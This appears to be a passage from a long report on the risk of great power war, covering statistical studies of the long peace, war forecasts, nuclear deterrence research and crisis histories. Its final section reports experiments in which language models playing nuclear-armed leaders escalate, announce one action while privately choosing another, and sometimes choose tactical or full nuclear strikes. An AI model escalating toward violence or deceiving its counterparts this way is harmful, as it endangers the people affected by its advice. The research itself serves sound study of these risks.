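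Besides nuclear weapons, supporters of this view suggest the spread of democracy and the growth of trade as causes. According to 80,000 Hours, the share of countries that are democracies rose from under 10% in 1945 to about half today, and democracies have almost never fought each other. World exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, which gave governments more to lose from war. But the spread of democracy cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union stayed at peace, and it offers little reassurance about China and Russia today. Trade gives the United States and China a stronger reason to avoid war, though Europe's great powers also traded heavily with each other before 1914.

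Clauset tested whether luck alone could have produced the long peace. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen of these began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many histories, keeping the start dates of all 95 wars but drawing each war's size at random from the list. A period at least as long and as peaceful as the real one appeared in 62% of these histories. If large wars continue at their post-war rate, Clauset estimates that it will take about another hundred years to show that the long peace was not just luck.

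Clauset's test allows the quiet period to fall anywhere in the record. Gaddis and Pinker claim that the world changed at a particular time, and a quiet period at that time is less likely to occur by chance than one at any time. The main version of the test also keeps the wars' real starting dates, so it cannot detect a change in how often wars begin. But Clauset found separately that the gaps between wars were consistent with a constant rate, and two other versions of his model gave similar results. He accepts that the risk may have fallen since 1945, but not dramatically.

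Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, came to a similar conclusion from a data set that covers almost two thousand years. Ancient death tolls are often little better than guesses, but they adjusted their analysis for this. They found no visible trend in the number of conflicts over the last 500 years. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that the time since the last very large conflict gives little information about when the next will come. In *Forecasting* (2020), a review by many specialists, Cirillo claims that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. That is too strong, because a long peace is more likely in a safer world and is therefore some evidence of one, though not proof.

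Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) also considered clashes too small to count as wars. It divided the number of incidents in which both sides used force by the number of pairs of states that might realistically fight, such as neighbours. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since the early 19th century except the world wars, and the rate fell only when it ended. Braumoeller found no clear trend in how deadly wars were. However, he too relied on Correlates of War, so his early figures mostly describe Europe in the unusually calm decades after Napoleon's defeat.

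Other statisticians looked for a change point, a date at which one pattern of wars gave way to another. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) used the same list of 95 wars as Clauset but modelled wars of all sizes, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the largest. They found that the pattern probably changed for the better, most likely in 1950, though the date is far from certain. An earlier analysis by Hjort favoured 1965, as PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* reported, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) still treats 1939 and 1965 as serious candidates. Hjort told the magazine Apollon that wars before and after the change clearly differ in size, even though its exact date is unknown.

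Fagan and colleagues used a method that does not assume any particular curve and can find several change points. They first checked it on artificial data with known change points. In the real data they found changes around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994. Both world wars fell between 1910 and 1950, so those decades may have been unusually violent. The period after 1950 would then be partly a return to normal, and the long peace less of an achievement than it looks.

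The best evidence for a real decline comes from Spagat and colleagues, who used the broader Project Mars list. From 1800 to 1950, about 1.34 conventional wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. The probability of so few by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. For wars with more than about 4,200 battle deaths, they expected about 40 and found 28, and the probability of so few by chance is about 3%.

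Their evidence is much weaker for the largest wars. Once they excluded wars with fewer than about 8,000 battle deaths, they could no longer confidently rule out chance. Large wars are so rare that the test would easily miss a real decline, so this result does not show that they are as frequent as ever. There were three wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths in the 19th century, seven from 1900 to 1950 and four from 1951 to 2011, or roughly 3, 14 and 7 per century. Such wars were about half as common after 1950 as in the preceding half-century, but about twice as common as in the 19th century.

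The choice of 1950 also makes the result look stronger than it is, because earlier studies had already picked out that year from many of the same wars. Spagat and his co-authors defend the date on historical grounds, arguing that American planners had barely considered limited war before Korea. North Korea then failed to conquer the South, and American-led forces failed to conquer the North, with terrible losses on both sides. In their view, this taught the superpowers that it was very risky to overturn the status quo by force. That is a plausible reason for great powers to have become more careful, though historians might have found an equally plausible one for another date.

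Part of the dispute is about how to measure the size of a war. Spagat and colleagues find much stronger evidence of decline when they divide battle deaths by world population, which gives the risk to an average person. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it will nearly always produce a decline, even if wars are as frequent and deadly as before. The per-person figure is better for judging whether individuals have become safer, while raw numbers are better for judging whether states have become less likely to fight a war that kills ten million people.

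Together, these studies make it likely that conventional wars of all sizes have become less frequent since 1950. They cannot show whether the same is true of wars between great powers, because there have been too few of those wars to test.

### Wars larger than any on record

Clauset estimates that if nothing has changed, there is a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. A simple calculation gives 42%. One war in 95 was that large, and about 52 wars begin per century, so the chance that none of them is as large is (94/95)⁵², or about 58%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a single war, and the same method would give a very different answer if the Second World War had ended in 1940.

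Estimates for even larger wars depend on the fitted curve. Extending Clauset's power law gives a chance of about 1 in 3,000 that any given war would kill eight billion people in battle, roughly all of humanity. Braumoeller's model gives about 1 in 3,300. 80,000 Hours multiplies this by 50 wars in the next century to get a 1.5% chance of extinction, but considers the result too high.

Such a war would be almost 500 times larger than the Second World War, so small errors in the curve can change its estimated probability a lot. The chance per war would be about 1 in 8,000 with an exponent of 1.60 and about 1 in 1,100 with an exponent of 1.46, and both exponents are within Clauset's margin of error. A different type of curve could give a far smaller chance, and a 2009 study by Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman found that several other types fitted the war data about as well as a power law.

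There are good reasons to expect the curve to bend downwards eventually. No war can kill more people than are alive, and Cirillo and Taleb's method builds in this limit. 80,000 Hours adds that a conventional war large enough to kill everyone would be extraordinarily difficult to organise, and that leaders would have strong reasons to stop before that point.

However, the curve need not bend just above the largest war so far. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, but 80,000 Hours estimates that Genghis Khan's conquests killed about 9.5%, without modern weapons. The same share today would be almost 800 million people. Battle deaths also omit civilians, so a war could kill everyone with far fewer than eight billion deaths in battle. Most of the wars in the data took place before nuclear weapons existed. The curve seems a reasonable warning that a war several times deadlier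 than the Second World War is possible, but not a reasonable way to estimate the chance of extinction.

### Forecasts of the next great power war

Founders Pledge estimates about a one-in-three chance of a major war, meaning one at least as large as the Second World War, in the next hundred years. The estimate combines three models. The first uses the historical rate of two major wars per century. The second assumes that a war of some kind begins every two years, with its size drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. The third assumes that the risk has been considerably lower since 1945. The researchers weighted the models by how convincing they found each one, so the estimate depends partly on their judgement.

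Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, later calculated a 45% chance of a major great power war between 2023 and 2100. He considered two possibilities, that the risk was still 2% a year or that it had fallen by 80% to 0.4%. Before taking the long peace into account, he gave the first a probability of 65%. The chance of 77 years of peace was 21% if the annual risk was 2% and 73% if it was 0.4%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the risk was still 2% therefore falls to (0.65 × 0.21) / (0.65 × 0.21 + 0.35 × 0.73), or about 35%. The chance of war in the following 77 years is 79% if the annual risk is 2% and 27% if it is 0.4%. The average, weighted by the updated probabilities, is 45%.

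Clare's starting opinion affects this result less than one might expect. If he had started with an 80% probability that the risk was unchanged, the result would have been about 55%. Starting with 40% would have given about 35%. But all these figures assume that the historical rate was 2%, which is based on a handful of wars, and that any improvement reduced it by exactly 80%, which is a guess.

The profile's forecast of about 30% before 2050 is higher than Clare's calculation would imply for such a short period, partly because the forecast includes smaller wars. A war qualifies if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and has the United States, China, Russia or India on each side. A border war between China and India could qualify even if it were far smaller than a world war.

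Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from many volunteers. In March 2023 its users gave a 20% chance of a third world war before 2050, defined as a war that kills more than ten million people and involves countries with a large share of the world's economy or population. In June 2023 they gave a 17% chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, 19% for China and India before 2035, and 20% for the United States and Russia before 2050. These forecasts predate the rise in conflicts between states in 2024 and 2025, and users may have changed their minds since.

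In a survey of 50 experts by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, the median estimates of the chance of conflict within the next 20 years were 20% for NATO and Russia, 12.5% for China and India, and 10% for the United States and China. 80,000 Hours gives the survey little weight because its report does not identify the experts or explain exactly what would count as a conflict.

Converting the forecasts into yearly rates makes them easier to compare, though they still refer to different events. The conversion assumes that the risk stays the same throughout each period.

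| Source | Event | Forecast | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's historical rate | General war | Two per century | 2% |
| Clauset, assuming no change | War with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War | 43% in 100 years | 0.6% |
| Founders Pledge | War on the scale of the Second World War or larger | About 33% in 100 years | 0.4% |
| Clare's calculation | Major great power war | 45% in 77 years | 0.8% |
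| 80,000 Hours | Great power war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year | About 30% before 2050 | 1.3% |
| Metaculus, March 2023 | World war with more than ten million deaths | 20% before 2050 | 0.8% |

The forecasts are closer together than you might expect from the arguments over the long peace, but they are not independent. Founders Pledge and Clare both start from the rate of two wars per century, and Metaculus users can read the same research. If the historical rate is misleading, perhaps because nuclear weapons or AI have changed the incentives for war, most of the forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

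No one can yet check how accurate these long-range forecasts are. 80,000 Hours trusts Metaculus more than the expert survey because there is some evidence that its forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. But that evidence comes from questions whose answers are already known, unlike whether there will be a great power war by 2050. Another ten years without such a war would do little to show which forecasts are right, because the chance of a peaceful decade is 82% if the annual risk is 2% and 96% if it is 0.4%.

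## How well nuclear deterrence has worked: statistical tests and crisis histories

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Many scholars credit deterrence for this and for the long peace between great powers. Others think nuclear-armed states had plenty of other reasons not to fight, or got through a few crises by luck. Wars between nuclear-armed states are so rare that statistical tests have not settled the question, and much of the evidence comes from close study of individual crises.

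### What nuclear weapons are supposed to prevent

Deterrence depends on both how likely retaliation is and how much harm it would do. If a government would gain 10 units of value from seizing a neighbour's province and lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation, any chance of retaliation above 1% should deter it.

The chance that a defender will use nuclear weapons depends on what it has at stake. A state that had just lost several cities to nuclear missiles would very probably fire back. It would be much less likely to start a nuclear war over a border post or because a rival had refused a demand. Nuclear weapons might therefore deter nuclear attacks without deterring conventional wars, and they might deter both without helping their owners force concessions from other states.

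The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, although neither opponent could have retaliated in kind. Moral revulsion or the political consequences of using them must explain at least some of the restraint.

Nuclear weapons have failed to deter conventional attacks several times. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Both wars were over limited territory, and neither put the nuclear state's survival at immediate risk. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in their use of violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect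 on how often crises occurred.

### Whether nuclear-armed states fight each other less

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) compared pairs of states year by year and found that the odds of war fell steeply when both had nuclear weapons and rose when only one did. It also found more risk-taking in minor disputes, which fits the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that two states that feel safe from nuclear war may feel freer to fight small wars.

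*Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) reports 62 wars in about 454,800 pair-years in which at most one state had nuclear weapons, and none in the 805 pair-years in which both states had them. At the average rate for the other pairs, we would expect only 0.11 wars in 805 pair-years, so there would be a 90% chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons had no effect.

The average pair of countries is a poor comparison because it is more like Botswana and Costa Rica than the United States and Russia. The result looks more impressive if pairs that acquire nuclear weapons were unusually hostile beforehand.

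| War risk without nuclear weapons, compared with the average pair | Wars expected in 805 pair-years | Chance of no war |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.11 | 90% |
| 10 times higher | 1.1 | 33% |
| 25 times higher | 2.7 | 6% |
| 100 times higher | 11 | Under 0.01% |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) calculated in *No paradox here?* that nuclear pairs averaged about 25 times as much conflict as non-nuclear pairs. But their measure includes minor disputes, and nuclear weapons may have affected it.

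Earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2013) attribute this exaggeration to a computational error. When one group contains no wars, as in these data, a standard statistical model cannot produce a finite estimate. A common correction is equivalent to adding half a case to every cell of the table. Beiser-McGrath shows that this reverses the result, because half a war in 806 pair-years is a higher rate than 62.5 wars in about 454,800.

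A single event could do the same. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and more than 1,000 people died by Uppsala's count. Adding this one war to the 805 pair-years would make war between nuclear states about nine times as common as war between other pairs of states.

In their full reanalysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars. These pairs were also not more prone to minor clashes, after accounting for their history before they had the weapons. Bell and Miller point out that nuclear-armed states have other reasons to avoid war, including the damage a conventional war between great powers would do and the distance between most of them. But so few wars would be expected between these states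 that the test could easily miss an effect even if nuclear weapons halved the risk.

Other researchers have tried to make fairer comparisons. For each of three hostile pairs of states, Bailo and Goldsmith combined data from other pairs to build an artificial "non-nuclear" version, then compared it with what actually happened. Only one of the three fitted the stability-instability paradox. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, another reanalysis of Bell and Miller's data, found that other states were less likely to target nuclear-armed states in military disputes. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict, a form of limited conflict they think earlier studies overlooked, so some of the violence may have shifted into that form.

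### Whether nuclear threats win concessions

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) argues that nuclear weapons may help states defend what they have but do not help them take what they want. A nuclear strike could destroy a disputed city but not capture it, and a state whose survival is not in danger would suffer enormous diplomatic damage if it carried out its threat.

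Their later book chapter, *Standoffs*, covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. A threat counted as successful if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and other challengers 32%. Adjusted for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the figures were 29% and 41%, a gap that chance could explain. For instance, the American nuclear arsenal did not lead Iran to release the embassy hostages it took in 1979, though releasing them would have done little harm to Iran's security.

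Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached the opposite conclusion. He found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with more warheads was more likely to win. He argues that this side would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore accept a higher risk of one. Suppose both sides value a prize at 10, and one would lose 50 in a war while the other would lose 100. The first can accept a risk of up to about 20%, and the second about 10%. If they would lose 1,000 and 1,100 instead, their limits are about 1% and 0.9%, and superiority hardly matters. Much of the disagreement is about which example better describes two states that can both retaliate.

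The two sides also distrust each other's data. *Standoffs* points out that about 85% of the crisis observations in the data set Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. One supposed American victory over the Soviet Union was a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo, which the Soviets had only denounced. Kroenig replies that in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data even conventional strength doesn't help a state get its way, which he takes as a sign of faulty coding. Higgins et al. reran Kroenig's analysis in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that his result disappeared under reasonable alternative choices. They also found that an assured second-strike capability seemed to matter more than having more warheads.

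All these studies have a selection problem, because governments choose which threats to make. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives the example of strong states that demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30%. If targets accept half of each group's demands, the success rates are identical, even though strength has tripled what a state can get. Targets also affect which cases enter the data, since those that expect to give way may do so before anyone makes a threat, leaving the most stubborn ones. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for several kinds of selection and their conclusion held, but reviewers in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* raised another, which is that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons.

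There are also very few relevant cases, because most threats by nuclear-armed states do not involve nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, found only ten threats since 1945 that combined a demand for change with an explicit or tacit threat of nuclear use. Three plausibly succeeded: against Japan in 1945, over Cuba in 1962 and against China in 1969. Even if the ten were a random sample, three successes would be compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

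### Cuba, October 1962

President Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. At first he and most of his advisers favoured an air strike, but after six days of secret deliberation he had chosen a naval blockade. If he had felt obliged to act on the first day, he would probably have bombed the island, where Soviet forces had tactical nuclear weapons that the Americans did not know about. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) reports that the Soviet commander of those weapons later warned that "only madmen" could start a war by using them.

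Communication was slow. A long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy on 26 October. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent his telegrams to Moscow through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. On 28 October Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would withdraw the missiles, partly because a letter might have arrived too late.

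The settlement depended on a secret promise. On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother Robert told Dobrynin that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months, provided the Soviets never mentioned the arrangement. American officials did not admit this until 1989, and for almost three decades many people believed that firmness alone had won the crisis. Deterrence made both leaders eager to avoid war, but both also made concessions.

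Earlier that day, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba had shot down an American U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb the responsible site in such a case, but Kennedy decided to wait.

### Submarine B-59

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers hunted the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line. Their crews dropped small depth charges as a signal to surface, without knowing that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but the Soviet captains later said they never received it. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) found that failing equipment and unreliable communications may have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than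 once.

The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, quoted in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov recalled the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted the deputy political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

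At a 1997 conference, Arkhipov recalled that the danger arose while the submarine was on the surface. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, fired their cannons and blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights, according to a report republished by History News Network. In this version, Savitsky lost his nerve because he could have mistaken the planes' actions for an attack. The National Security Archive (2022) credits Arkhipov with helping Savitsky avoid a catastrophic decision.

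Popular retellings go further, such as The National Interest's *Exposed*, which says that two officers' approval would normally have been enough to fire and that Arkhipov was on board only by coincidence. Orlov, however, described a consultation and did not mention Arkhipov winning a vote. Orlov's claim that Savitsky ordered the crew to assemble the torpedo was controversial, according to the National Security Archive (2012), which published Arkhipov's account ten years later. It seems likely that the captain was under enough strain to consider firing and that Arkhipov helped calm him. How close he came to firing is uncertain because the accounts rest on memories recorded decades later.

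### The autumn of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations were already terrible after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, so the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to advise his superiors. He reported a malfunction because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

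Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for ground radars, which would have shown nothing. But they would have had less time and a more frightening message, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill. Nobody on either side used the hotline between Moscow and Washington.

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. That year it used new message formats and periods of radio silence. Soviet commanders readied nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. American intelligence officers noticed some of this activity, but Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the alert level. A 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisory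 board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he did not know how worried the Soviets might be.

Historians disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put relations on a hair trigger. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used Eastern Bloc records to argue that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was coming. If Miles is right, the Soviet warning system worked reasonably well during the exercise. Either way, Western leaders learned of Soviet fears mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, rather than by asking the Soviets directly.

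### Russia's threats over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he ordered his nuclear forces into a "special mode of combat duty". American officials saw little change in what those forces were doing, kept their own alert level unchanged, and postponed a routine missile test.

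The most dangerous period was probably that autumn, when Ukraine was recapturing territory and Russian troops near Kherson risked encirclement. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% if those troops faced disaster. The assessment is secret, so nobody outside government can check how the analysts reached it. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said he had considered the risk genuine.

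The governments had weeks to respond, and they used several channels at once. American officials warned publicly of "catastrophic consequences" and gave the details in private. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone twice in three days in October, and Burns met his Russian counterpart in Ankara in November. The leaders of China and India publicly opposed nuclear use. Russia's withdrawal from Kherson in November removed the most likely trigger, and it is hard to say how much the warnings contributed. Russian commanders could have tried to hold the city, and Ukraine could have tried to trap them there.

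The war in Ukraine supports some claims about nuclear weapons better than others. NATO refused to send troops or impose a no-fly zone, largely for fear of war with Russia, and Russia did not bomb the supply depots in Poland. Both outcomes are what we would expect if each side's nuclear weapons deterred the other. But Russia's threats did not make Ukraine surrender or stop Western arms deliveries, though they seem to have delayed some weapons by many months. Nor did Russia's nuclear arsenal deter Ukraine from sending troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. A communication channel between Russia and the United States kept working throughout the war. In November 2024, Russia gave the United States about half an hour's notice before firing a new intermediate-range missile at the city of Dnipro, so that nobody would mistake it for a nuclear attack.

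### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, after two weeks of preparation, India fired missiles at nine sites and announced that it had avoided military targets. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and both sides sent drones. On 10 May India struck several air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired back at Indian bases.

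Although the governments had days to consider each step, their officers sometimes had only seconds. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile flying towards Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. He had an interest in making India look reckless, but the problem is real because radar cannot show what is inside a missile. Pakistan could have assumed that the warhead was nuclear, and India could have chosen not to target a base so close to Pakistan's nuclear command.

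The fighting ended that afternoon after Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart on a hotline the two armies had kept for decades. American officials had spent the previous night on the phone with both governments. Donald Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged it themselves.

Optimists can point out that the fighting stopped after four days without a ground invasion, and pessimists that two nuclear-armed states bombed each other's air bases, which neither had done at Kargil. In Powell's more recent work, as Bailo and Goldsmith describe it, using more conventional force improves a state's chances in a limited fight but also raises the risk of nuclear war, which fits both views. Scholars may never agree on why India stopped where it did. They still disagree about Kargil, where one attributes India's restraint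 to concern for world opinion and another to Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

### Normal accidents or working safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw (complexity) and one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene (tight coupling). Scott Sagan applied the idea to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

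In one of Sagan's examples, a safeguard against sabotage nearly put nuclear-armed aircraft into the air during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and set off a sabotage alarm that rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it sounded the order to take off instead. Pilots ran to their fighters and were already heading for the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

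Other scholars believe that organisations can run dangerous technology safely for long periods if they train constantly and check everything more than once. They can point out that someone did stop the planes. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and dismissed the alarm within minutes. On this view Petrov was also a safeguard, because the Soviet designers had included a person to judge whether an alarm made sense.

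The dispute depends largely on whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose a false alarm must pass three checks, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three checks fail together once in 1,000 alarms. Now suppose that one alarm in ten occurs during a severe crisis, when exhausted and frightened people make each check fail half the time. If the checks are reliable enough at other times that each still fails one time in ten overall, all three fail together about once in 80 alarms. Sagan's evidence suggests that crises do make safeguards more likely to fail, because forces disperse, improvise and load weapons in a hurry.

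The number of near misses does not settle the argument. If there have been ten serious ones and none led to nuclear war, the chance that such an incident leads to war could be anywhere from close to zero to about 26%. Above that, the probability of ten escapes in a row would be less than 5%, the usual threshold for a surprising result. Researchers also disagree on the count, because governments hide some incidents while journalists and participants exaggerate others.

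### Learning from a world that survived

Historians can study a nuclear crisis only if historians and records survive it. If an officer in Petrov's position had reported an attack and a nuclear war had followed, there might be no record of his decision. The most famous near misses therefore involve people who refused to escalate, and we can learn little from them about how often people in general would refuse. The bias is smaller for errors that other safeguards caught, since those do appear in the record.

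The same problem affects what anyone can infer from eight decades of survival. Suppose you think it equally likely that the world had a 90% or a 30% chance of avoiding nuclear war since 1945. By Bayes' rule, survival should raise your confidence in the 90% figure from 50% to 75%. Some philosophers object that survival is no evidence at all if a war would have left nobody alive to consider the question, because anyone considering it was then certain to find that no war had happened.

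The objection is much weaker if many people would have survived a nuclear war. If the war would have reduced the number of people later able to study the question by 30%, then even by the philosophers' reasoning, a randomly chosen person who finds that there was no war should be about 71% confident in the safer possibility, almost the same as before. A war in 1962 would have killed an enormous number of people but probably not everyone, so the record since then is real evidence about the risk of nuclear war, though much poorer evidence about the risk of a war that kills everyone.

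### Time, refusal and private channels

Leaders often had days to decide in these crises, while their subordinates had minutes or seconds. Kennedy's six days of secret discussion would have mattered little if Savitsky had fired his torpedo. These subordinates relied on judgements that did not come from any procedure, such as Petrov's sense that five missiles were too few for a real attack, and they had some freedom to act on them. Requiring officers to pass on every alarm, or having a machine do so automatically, removes that chance to stop a mistake.

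Private channels let leaders back down without humiliation, but governments have usually built them only after a scare. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, and it opened that August. It began as a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, because written messages gave leaders time to think and translators time to be accurate. A cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as a backup. Satellite links were added in the 1970s, fax machines in the 1980s and email in 2008.

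The hotline first proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

Hotlines are useful only if governments use them. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between them to give a warning. The United States and China agreed on a line between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

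## Experiments: how language models and people behave in simulated crises

Researchers study simulated crises as well as past ones. Many recent experiments use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because armed forces and foreign ministries have begun to use these models for analysis and advice. In the simulations, the models threaten to use nuclear weapons fairly readily. How often they then use them depends heavily on the design of the experiment, so no single figure describes their behaviour.

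### The first experiments

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, make military and diplomatic decisions for simulated nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation. But all five escalated somewhat at first, and in rare cases most of them escalated to violent or nuclear action. In the same year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were more aggressive than the experts, were easily swayed by the framing of the scenario, and took little account of what kind of opponent they faced.

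People who use these models may be able to avoid much of this escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple, non-technical measures and found that they greatly reduced it.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a much more elaborate experiment. He had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The two countries were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology, while the other had 347 warheads and a far larger army.

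On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw only a description of each option, not the score Payne had given it. Announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" scored 125, for example, and a single tactical nuclear strike on a military target scored 450. The side that chose the higher-scoring option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

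Payne also added accidents. Any choice at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced by an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

The table shows how far each model went. Each appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its own copy.

| Model | Reached a tactical nuclear strike or higher | Reached a threat to destroy cities or higher | Reached full nuclear war |
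|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Only one of the three full nuclear wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities.

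Nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down. After a model took any nuclear-level action, from an announcement upwards, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time. For tactical strikes and anything higher, Payne gives the rate as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

### What the 95% figure counts

News coverage of the experiment often reported that 95% of the games involved nuclear threats or nuclear use, but accounts differ on which. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for nuclear threats in its headline and opening sentence, then quotes Payne using it for tactical nuclear use.

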